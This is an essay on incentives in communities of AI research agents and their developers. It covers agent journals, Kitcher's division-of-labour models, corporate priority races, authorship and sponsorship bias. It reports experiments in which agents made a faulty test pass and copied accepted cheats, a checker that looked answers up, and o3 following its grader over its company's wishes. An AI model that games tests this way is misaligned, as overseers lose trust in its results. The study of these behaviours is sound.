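Agents in one laboratory also founded a journal. During a pause in refereeing, its agent editor read the code behind three submissions and found that none of it supported the papers' claims. In one, the program meant to check answers had looked them up instead. A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 percent to 64.6 percent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

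Probably few human authors would have acted so quickly, but these agents had little to lose. People set the budgets and chose the research topics, so an agent apparently didn't lose computing time by correcting an error. Most of the corrections were to claims only hours old, which other agents had not yet built much on. Correcting them was more like fixing a draft than like retracting years of published attacks on quasicrystals, as Pauling would have had to do. The first laboratory also had a structured replication process that may have prompted many of the corrections, and nobody knows how many of the other 42 agents had errors to correct.

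Research City could provide a better test because its designers control whether the judges see an agent's record. The designers could give the same principal investigators the same flawed finding and tell only half of them that a retraction would count against their next proposal.

Visible standing did have one effect in the 936-agent community. Maier reports that in controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores copied an early leader instead of exploring. Copying a leader is a sensible way for an agent to get a high score, but if every agent does it, approaches that might have done better go untested. A visible reputation could easily have the same effect.

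Agents without careers may also have less reason to be original. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts. In continual learning (learning new tasks without forgetting old ones), 20 percent of the agents' studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 90 percent of human papers.

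Human careers reward people for introducing and naming new things, so incentives could explain some of the gap between the human papers and the agents' studies. But the human papers had been accepted at leading conferences, which select for novelty, and the agents' studies had not been selected this way. In a comparison with ordinary human preprints that Maier describes, the gap in novelty is only 0.39 points on a ten-point scale.

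### How accepted cheats spread

Agents can also learn from a public record which shortcuts other agents got away with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

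Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of accepted and rejected work, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. The sentence added no information about the problem, only about what would earn acceptance, so this result comes close to passing the stake test, although some agents may have read the sentence as permission to cheat.

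One accepted cheat in the record raised the rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, from 44 to 96 percent. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9 to 86 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Seeing an accepted cheat therefore does not always lead a model to cheat, although Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did.

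All 84 agents copied a cheat when it was recorded as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it was recorded as their own earlier attempt, so loyalty to their own work doesn't explain the copying. Agents seem to have copied what worked for others, much as new laboratories do in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, but within minutes instead of over a generation.

Vaid tested how far cheating would spread from a single agent by planting one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without any labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. That gap may overstate the neighbours' influence, because the experiment controlled where the cheating started but not where it spread. The networks also worked on two different problems, and on one of them only the planted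 agents cheated. The experiments that changed only the record are stronger evidence that agents copy.

Memory affected how long the habit lasted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. An agent that keeps its full history might therefore retain bad habits that a reset would mostly remove.

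These were programming exercises with an obvious way to cheat, and no agent's future funding depended on the result. In research, a shortcut is often harder to tell from a legitimate choice, which could make copying more common.

### Why a field needs some stubborn members

It could be a mistake to remove every analogue of a career incentive so that each AI researcher simply works on whatever theory the evidence favours. Kitcher (1990) explains why in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. If the evidence for two theories is almost equal and every scientist is perfectly rational, they will all work on the one that is slightly ahead. When an experiment puts the other ahead, they will all switch to it. A community that wanted the truth would rather have people working on both.

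Kitcher thinks we may owe something to a "stubborn minority". In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that continents could not move. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea that continents move, and it turned out to be right.

A small example, using one of Kitcher's formulas with invented numbers, shows how much a division of labour can help. Ten researchers want to find the structure of a molecule. Method A has at most a 60 percent chance of success and method B at most 30 percent, and only one of them can work. Each additional researcher closes half of the remaining gap to a method's maximum, so n researchers on method A succeed with probability

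0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

The formula for B is the same, with 0.3 in place of 0.6. The table shows what happens as researchers move from A to B.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds | Chance that either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.9% | 0% | 59.9% |
| 7 | 3 | 59.5% | 26.3% | 85.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 59.1% | 28.1% | 87.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 58.1% | 29.1% | 87.2% |

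If ten researchers each choose the better method, they will all work on method A, and the community will have a 60 percent chance of success. If they instead care only about a prize that goes to a randomly chosen user of the successful method, each has about a 6 percent chance of winning when all ten work on A. A researcher who moves alone to method B has a 15 percent chance, so people begin to leave A.

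The prize-seekers stop switching when seven are on A and three are on B. Each researcher on A then has an 8.5 percent chance of the prize, which would fall to 7 percent if that researcher moved to B. Each researcher on B has an 8.75 percent chance, which would fall to 7.5 percent after a move to A. Together they have a nearly 86 percent chance of finding the structure, close to the best possible, although none of them was trying to help the community.

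Michael Strevens takes this further in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), explaining the rule that only the first discoverer gets credit as a way to spread effort efficiently across research programmes. Michael Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes work with Ryan Muldoon in which slightly weakening two key assumptions completely changed how Kitcher's and Strevens's models behaved. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that Kitcher and Strevens take for granted that findings will replicate, and that rewarding only the first discoverer discourages anyone from checking.

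Stubbornness can also help a field recover from misleading early results. Suppose the better of two treatments does badly in its first few trials. If every researcher switches to the other treatment after seeing those results, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. In simulations of such problems, Zollman (2007) found that communities could be more reliable when their members knew less about one another's results, though they took longer to reach the right answer.

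Research on stomach ulcers may be a real example. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and for decades most researchers blamed acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for showing that a bacterium was the main cause. Scholars dispute how much the 1954 study caused the delay.

*In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More?* (2017) argues that the advantage of knowing less holds only for some settings of the model. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning*, discuss how confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against one's own beliefs, can help a group by making its members more dogmatic. A field benefits from disagreement that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then ends. In Gabriel and O'Connor's earlier simulations, moderate bias often helped, but a stronger form left groups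 permanently divided.

AI researchers may not need careers to sustain temporary disagreement. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists stubborn habits as only one of several ways to do so, along with noisy communication and sparse networks. Research City limits communication by having its laboratories present results at periodic conferences, and it makes some principal investigators "mavericks" that avoid approaches others have taken.

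An operator can also assign agents directly to the less promising method. Human scientists may find it hard to spend years on a theory they think is wrong, but an agent can work on method B and still report honestly that A is more likely to succeed. Assignment might work better than a prize. Suppose everyone wrongly believes that B has at most a 5 percent chance of success. A lone researcher would expect a 2.5 percent chance of winning with B and would stay with A. But an operator with the same belief would still do best to put three agents on B, because seven are enough to bring A close to its maximum chance of success.

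In practice an operator rarely knows the possible methods in advance, let alone how quickly each responds to more work, so Asaria and colleagues prefer to let principal investigators propose their own projects. Their judges scored proposals about twelve points lower out of 100 for boldness than for method or value. The agents may have proposed few risky ideas, or the boldness judge may have been too harsh.

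Large communities may also struggle to adopt a method that needs many workers before it produces anything, because nobody gains by switching to it first. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can solve this by moving their whole group to it, and a principal investigator with a hundred agents could do the same.

Removing every analogue of career and prestige incentives could therefore do harm if operators don't replace them with anything. The risk is greatest where all the agents run on one model, see the same results immediately and choose their own projects.

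### Lotteries, null results and independent reviewers

If judges can see reputations, Research City's design adds a lottery among proposals that score close to the funding line. In the example of two equal laboratories, a lottery that covered the one-point bonus would give each about five of the ten grants, and the chance that either would win all ten is 0.2 percent. But the lottery has to cover a range of scores at least as wide as the advantage from reputation, and a wider range means more good proposals lose to weaker ones.

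Hiding reputations from the judges would be simpler, but it would discard useful evidence, and AI reviewers can sometimes recognise authors from the text alone.

Credit for null results seems to have worked in the 936-agent community, at least as measured by citations. It could also reward bad experiments, since the easiest way to find no effect is to run a study too small to detect one. In 68 percent of 552 abstracts reporting null results, the agents mistook the lack of a significant effect for proof that there was none. Credit should therefore depend on whether the experiment could have detected an effect large enough to matter.

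Credit alone also won't make agents propose hypotheses that predict no effect. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), another report on the survey of 6,749 scientists, describes an analysis of 39 million papers in which claims of no effect fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. This decline is consistent with the finding that models almost never suggest such hypotheses unprompted, though its timing doesn't prove that AI caused it.

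Giving agents credit for declining to propose could also help limit the number of proposals. Proposals take agents almost no effort, and one small call in Research City drew close to a hundred. If only funded projects build a reputation, agents have an incentive to apply for everything. Research City already records refusals and the reasons for them. A laboratory could also count a refusal as a success if another team does the work and it fails for the reason given. Refusals that give only vague reasons should earn no credit, because agents would otherwise produce them as freely as proposals.

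Reviewers need to be independent of the agents they check, which takes more than preventing contact between them. Research City has "skeptics" that compete for grants to replicate or refute others' results and never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. This removes the most direct opportunity for favours, but a skeptic may still miss a flaw because it runs on the same model as the author. To reduce this risk, MoltJournal tries to choose reviewers from different operators and model families. About two-thirds of the 936-agent community ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same family shared blind spots.

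Skeptics also have a stake if they earn credit for finding faults. In the 936-agent community's journal, a guest editor turned 276 criticisms by referees into programs and ran them on the papers' data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones in 24 of 120. Crediting every criticism would therefore reward many that didn't change the conclusion. Skeptics would have a reason to be accurate if they earned credit only for criticisms that survive such a test.

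Even a good reviewer may not stop a bad method from spreading. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped much more if they came early. In teams with one cheater whose work had no label, two warnings reduced the number of cheaters from 61 to 2 out of 80. Once a cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

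Vaid recommends checking work against hidden tests before accepting it, and suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop others from copying them. Removing them would conflict with the public logs that MoltJournal relies on for accountability. A possible compromise is to keep the full log for auditors and show working agents only the results that have passed.

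## The interests of the companies that run AI researchers

An AI researcher that doesn't care which theory is right can still produce research that protects the one its owner favors. In the switching condition, a fresh agent has no reputation to lose (L = 0), but the company that runs it may have told customers, investors and regulators that a particular method works. Companies also outlast their models, so a developer can retire the agents that worked on a method and assign their successors to it for the same commercial reasons.

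A favoured agenda is a research programme whose success a developer has commercial, reputational or strategic reasons to want. The developer may have chosen the method on good evidence, so having a favoured agenda isn't necessarily a mistake. Applied to a company, the stake test is whether it would fund, judge and publish the work differently if its products didn't depend on the answer. Experimenters can't rerun a company with different stakes, as they can an agent, so the evidence comes mostly from other industries and from what employees and outsiders report.

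### From the choice of question to the published record

A company first influences its AI researchers' work by deciding which questions get computing time. Agents may investigate a question impartially, but only if somebody pays for it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how students at the California Institute of Technology planned the Mathathon, a 40-hour contest in which teams would use AI to solve open problems. Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged $1 million in computing credits. Several thousand people signed a letter against the event, partly because they feared that AI companies would take credit for the students' work.

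The organisers and their critics then agreed on a different goal, finding new proofs of old results whose existing proofs are long and hard to understand. OpenAI dropped its sponsorship as their talks were starting, and soon afterwards Anthropic and the organisers agreed to part ways. A clearer proof of an old theorem can help mathematicians a great deal, but it brings little publicity to the company whose model found it. The companies may have left just to avoid the controversy, so the episode doesn't show that they would have refused to pay for the new format.

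The company also decides what its agents learn to value, so it can lead them to favour its interests without telling them to. In the experiment on reward-seeking in o3, the version from late in training mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, even when it believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. A company's choice of training reward may therefore matter more than its stated values. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behaviour, forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. But an agent rewarded for the score of the company's own method could obey that rule and still advance an agenda the company favours.

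Someone must also decide which results count as success. A developer that wants to show that its monitoring software works can test it on misbehaviour that its staff planted or on misbehaviour that nobody planned. The first test is easier to run and probably easier to pass. The developer may also demand stronger proof of bad news than of good news. Engineers are right to check a surprising failure for bugs, but the process becomes biased if they check surprising successes less carefully.

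The last decision is what to publish. Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms (*OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). Its four sources said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. One of those who left, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

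OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems. A spokesperson said the company had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research. Without a list of the studies OpenAI decided not to publish, outsiders can't judge whether those studies were inconvenient or merely weak. But the economists could at least resign and tell someone why, which an AI researcher normally can't do.

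### A thousand agents for a method and ten against it

These decisions can add up to a strong bias even if every agent is honest. Suppose a developer wants to release a new model, and its safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) rests on one method for detecting deception. It sets 1,000 agents to improve the method and 10 to refute it. Suppose also that the method has a serious flaw, and that each refuting agent has an independent 2 percent chance of finding it before the release date. With n refuting agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

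1 − 0.98ⁿ

For ten agents this is about 18 percent. A regulator who initially gave the method a 50 percent chance of being flawed should still put that chance at 45 percent after hearing that ten agents found nothing.

| Agents trying to refute the method | Chance that they find a real flaw | Chance that the method is flawed if they find none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 45% |
| 50 | 64% | 27% |
| 100 | 87% | 12% |

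Moving 90 of the 1,000 agents from improvement to refutation would make the search almost five times as likely to find the flaw, and would slow the improvements by perhaps a tenth. A developer would probably make that change if it mainly wanted to know whether the method works, but might not if it mainly wanted to keep its release date.

The standard for accepting a flaw can weaken the search further. Suppose the developer accepts a flaw only after two other teams reproduce it, and each team reproduces a real flaw half the time. Each refuting agent's chance of getting a flaw accepted falls from 2 to 0.5 percent, and the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds falls from 18 to about 5 percent. The developer may still accept an improvement after a single good run.

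The literature would then look one-sided, because the developer could publish 100 papers on improving the method for each one on refuting it. Later models would learn from those papers, and a reward model trained on citations would probably learn to rate work on this method highly.

A ratio of 100 to 1 doesn't prove bias by itself. Improving a method may take more work than testing it, and if each refuting agent had a 20 percent chance of finding the flaw, at least one of ten would find it 89 percent of the time. The example assumes that the agents search independently, but copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so a hundred of them would probably do worse than the results in the table.

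### Companies racing for credit

AI companies now seem to compete for priority in discoveries much as scientists do. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The model proved that, under these equations, a fluid's speed can become infinite within a finite time.

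*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and put the cost in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize, and presented the proof as evidence of how quickly its systems were improving. It therefore spent more than the prize was worth on a proof it can't sell. It was partly testing a new model, but reputation was probably a large part of what it gained.

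Rivalry also influenced the timing. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related problems for almost a year, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company started after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem: "We were curious if ours could do it too." *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the agents finished about 88 hours after the first of them started. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI announced the proof 12 hours after Buckmaster announced his and Alpöge's work showing that the Euler equations, a related description of fluids, can break down.

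Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. Smithsonian magazine quotes him as saying that he didn't know and wasn't accusing anyone. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents hadn't seen the pair's work before it was public. The company said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. It later issued a stronger denial.

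Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's proof uses a method similar to the one the pair were using, although Altman thought the approaches looked different. A shared method would be weak evidence of copying, because two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, originally developed it.

OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write the paper about OpenAI's result. But according to Willison's summary of Buckmaster's statement, the company would not invite Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. Company rivalry can therefore affect which people get credit, even when a machine found the proof. It doesn't always obscure people's contributions. In November Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*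 (Pagel, 2026) notes that he announced it in four pages on his own website.

A similar dispute arose in biology two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, when Anthropic said that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. Claude had found repeated DNA sequences near the genes for certain enzymes. The sequences resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Zhang (2026), in *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验*, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected. Mestre's group had studied related enzymes since 2022 and shared unpublished material with Claude while using it for their research.

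Mestre had no proof that Anthropic had used this material and couldn't say whether it had influenced the discovery. Anthropic said it hadn't known of any earlier description of the same biology and that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations. It also said that Claude's contribution was to recognise that the enzymes belonged to a larger system.

Some scientists have responded by sharing less with AI systems. Zhang describes a geneticist in Münster who now uses AI only to check code, after replacing variable names with generic labels. A laboratory head in Auckland has forbidden students to upload protected material to commercial models. Such caution may not keep scientists ahead, since Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the safety organisation Resolution, thinks AI systems will often reach results first using only public knowledge.

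Many mathematicians object to the race itself. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but regard a solution as only a proxy for understanding. They argue that companies often rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. By their standard, OpenAI's thousands of agents could meet the company's goal and still do little for mathematics.

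A week later, the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to it in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before, for example with computer-assisted proofs. It may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, as it already does with some human proofs.

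A race for priority rewards speed and gives a company behind its rivals a strong reason to try something new, so it doesn't directly cause paradigm inertia. But it draws computing time towards already famous problems and gives the winner a public claim to protect. That claim is fairly safe in mathematics, where a program can check the proof. In biology, a company that had announced a discovery by its AI could be embarrassed if the discovery turned out to be already known or less important than the company had said.

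### Who signs the paper

Rules on authorship help determine who gains a reputation from AI research. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. OpenAI's practice drew attention in May 2026, when its paper on a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős named only "OpenAI" as the author. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said the result was an achievement of the whole company, so nobody should single out the people who wrote the prompts and checked the proof.

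Lance Fortnow accepts that reason in Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). The paper that confirmed the Higgs boson similarly gave a collaboration as its author, though it also listed nearly three thousand people at the end. Fortnow thinks OpenAI should do the same if it publishes in a journal. Once a company releases a model to the public, he would treat it as a tool, and a mathematician would have to disclose using it but wouldn't have to share authorship with the company.

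In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI defended its attribution practice by arguing that claiming human authorship of an AI-generated proof would misrepresent who did the work. Its staff had helped to prepare the manuscripts, and the company accepted responsibility for their correctness.

The main argument against AI authorship concerns responsibility. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that AI agents can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute, and that the scientists who use them should supervise them, disclose what the agents did and answer questions about the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose position most publishers follow, adds that an AI tool can't declare whether it has a conflict of interest. This is a serious problem when the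 tool's developer has an obvious conflict of interest.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, also reserves authorship for humans. The Association for Computing Machinery, a major computer science publisher, requires every author to be an identifiable human being and doesn't allow collective authorship. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* points out that OpenAI would therefore have to name people as authors to publish its ten results in one of the association's journals.

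One reader of that post argued that whoever takes credit for a paper's strengths should also take the blame for its faults, and asked whether AI companies would accept liability for the harm their systems do. Another would let an AI system be a co-author as long as a human took responsibility for everything in the paper. OpenAI's promise to stand behind its proofs partly answers the first reader. But OpenAI risks little when a proof checker has already approved the proofs, and a similar promise about a safety finding would be worth much more.

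Signing papers "Claude" or "OpenAI" also gives a brand a lasting reputation. Many models with different weights have carried the name Claude, so a discovery by one can make readers trust the next, which may be better or worse at research. A human author who loses faith in a company's method can leave and criticise it under the same name, but a brand stays with the company, so every paper published under it ties the credit more closely to the company's interests.

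### What sponsorship does to conclusions

Medicine offers the best evidence of how a funder's interest affects research. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with different kinds of funding. Studies paid for by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies had favourable results and conclusions, about 64 of every 100 manufacturer-funded studies would have favourable results and 67 would have favourable conclusions.

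The usual checks for flawed methods didn't explain the difference. The company-funded studies were about as well designed as the rest, and did better on blinding, the practice of hiding which treatment each patient receives. However, their conclusions matched their own results less often. Some of the gap may be innocent, because companies try to test only products that are likely to work. But a company can get the answer it wants from a careful study by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or measuring only the outcomes on which the drug does well. AI researchers are in much the same position as the doctors who run these trials, since a company can choose the question and still let them do the research honestly.

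There is very little comparable evidence about AI models. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots from five companies for manipulative behaviour, including bias towards the developer's own products, and concluded that some models were designed to favour those products. Biased answers alone can't show that a developer intended the bias, since a model may have picked it up from its maker's publicity in the training data. The test also used short conversations, and no published experiment seems to have measured whether AI researchers reach scientific conclusions that suit their developers.

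Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. The experimenter would give agents from several companies the same safety data about a product, attributing the product to the agent's own developer in some runs and to a rival in others. At $1.68 per analysis, the cost in the immigration experiment, a thousand runs would cost $1,680. If Claude agents rated Anthropic's product more favorably and GPT agents rated OpenAI's more favorably, the agents' loyalties would be a likelier explanation than the products' merits. The experiment would not measure the effect of the companies' choice of questions, which may well matter more.

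### When dropping a method pays

Companies also have strong reasons to abandon failing research. A university laboratory can keep getting grants for years to study a theory that is losing support, but a company that keeps funding a useless method may fall behind its competitors. Company managers can also reassign a whole team within weeks, and the staff who move usually keep their jobs and salaries.

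In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, published negative results on sparse autoencoders, a method it had invested in heavily. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, which researchers hope correspond to recognisable concepts. The team had released a large public collection of them the year before.

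In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) then tested whether the features helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The features did worse than a linear probe, a much simpler method that learns to read one property directly from the model's activity. The team published this result and made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still saw some uses for them.

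The team did change course, even though its members had skills and reputations invested in the method. But they had a clear task and a simple alternative to compare with, and no major product or release seems to have depended on the answer. The case is weaker evidence of what a company would do if a negative result could delay its main product.

A small calculation shows why the usual commercial discipline can fail. Suppose a company has begun to suspect that a method doesn't work. Let D be the cost of abandoning the method now, C the cost to the company if the failure comes to light later, and p the chance that it does. On purely financial grounds, abandoning the method pays when

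pC > D

For example, C might be $100 million and D $20 million. If the method is part of a product that customers use every day, p might be 0.9. Keeping the method then has an expected cost of $90 million, so the company should drop it. If customers would never notice the failure, p might be 0.05. The expected cost is then only $5 million, and the company saves money by keeping the method.

Parts of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, are closer to the second case. A method for detecting hidden goals in a model may find none because there are none or because it doesn't work. The model will write code and answer questions equally well either way, and the product may reach the market sooner if the method is useless. The failure might become obvious only after a serious accident. Much of the harm would then fall on other people, and the company's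 C leaves that harm out.

Many people who work on alignment would report a failed method however much it hurt their employer, so the calculation doesn't predict what any particular company will do, but it does show what outsiders can change. In the example, reporting the failure is in the company's interest only if p is above 20 percent. Outside tests could raise p, and D would fall if regulators and the public gave companies credit for admitting failures.

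### Replication, paid refutation and unpublished runs

Outside replication raises p most directly, if outsiders can get what they need. With a machine-checked proof, anyone can confirm a theorem, but they can't tell how much help the model had or how often it fails. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which is based on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, recommends that companies stop trying advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. Companies that need to test a model before they release it are unlikely to agree.

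Safety claims are harder to replicate than proofs because a method that works on one model may fail on another. Outsiders would need access to the original model and often a lot of computing time, and they should use agents from a different developer where possible. Even then, they can only check claims a company has chosen to publish.

Paying people to refute a favoured agenda would more directly correct the imbalance between 1,000 agents and 10. If the developer had to assign a tenth of its agents to refutation, about 100 would look for the flaw, and their chance of finding it would be around 87 percent. But if the developer can cancel the contract, the people who run those agents will have an ordinary career incentive to find nothing serious. An independent body should therefore hold the money, choose the refuters and guarantee their right to publish. This is probably the most useful available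 remedy for alignment research, where customers do little of the testing.

Disclosing unpublished runs is less burdensome, and outsiders already have reason to ask for it. OpenAI put the computing cost of its ten mathematical results at roughly $2,000 at its commercial prices. Willison (2026), in a note on *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took this to be the cost of each result and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. If his reading is right, each solution cost about $4,000 if OpenAI tried 20 problems in total, and about $200,000 if it tried 1,000. OpenAI disclosed more about its work on Navier–Stokes, explaining that it had set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others.

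Unsuccessful attempts can completely change what an experiment shows, though they don't make a proof any less correct. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared published antidepressant trials with the full set that companies had registered with the US drug regulator. The regulator judged 51 percent of the 74 registered trials positive, but 94 percent of the published trials appeared positive.

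Requiring researchers to register their main outcome in advance seems to help. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when registration was compulsory, only 2 of 25 did. Other things, including the quality of standard treatment, also changed over this period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

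AI companies could keep such a register with almost no extra work, because their software already logs each run. They might reasonably refuse to publish logs that would help competitors, but an auditor could read the full logs and publish only the number of attempts and failures. A company could still try an experiment outside the register and enter it only if it worked, so the auditor would also need records of how much computing time the company used.

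A register can't list experiments that nobody ran, so a developer could report every result from its 1,010 agents and still give a regulator a false sense of security, unless it also disclosed that only ten of them had been looking for flaws. With that number and an estimate of how hard the flaws are to find, the regulator could work out how weak the absence of reported flaws was as evidence that there were none.
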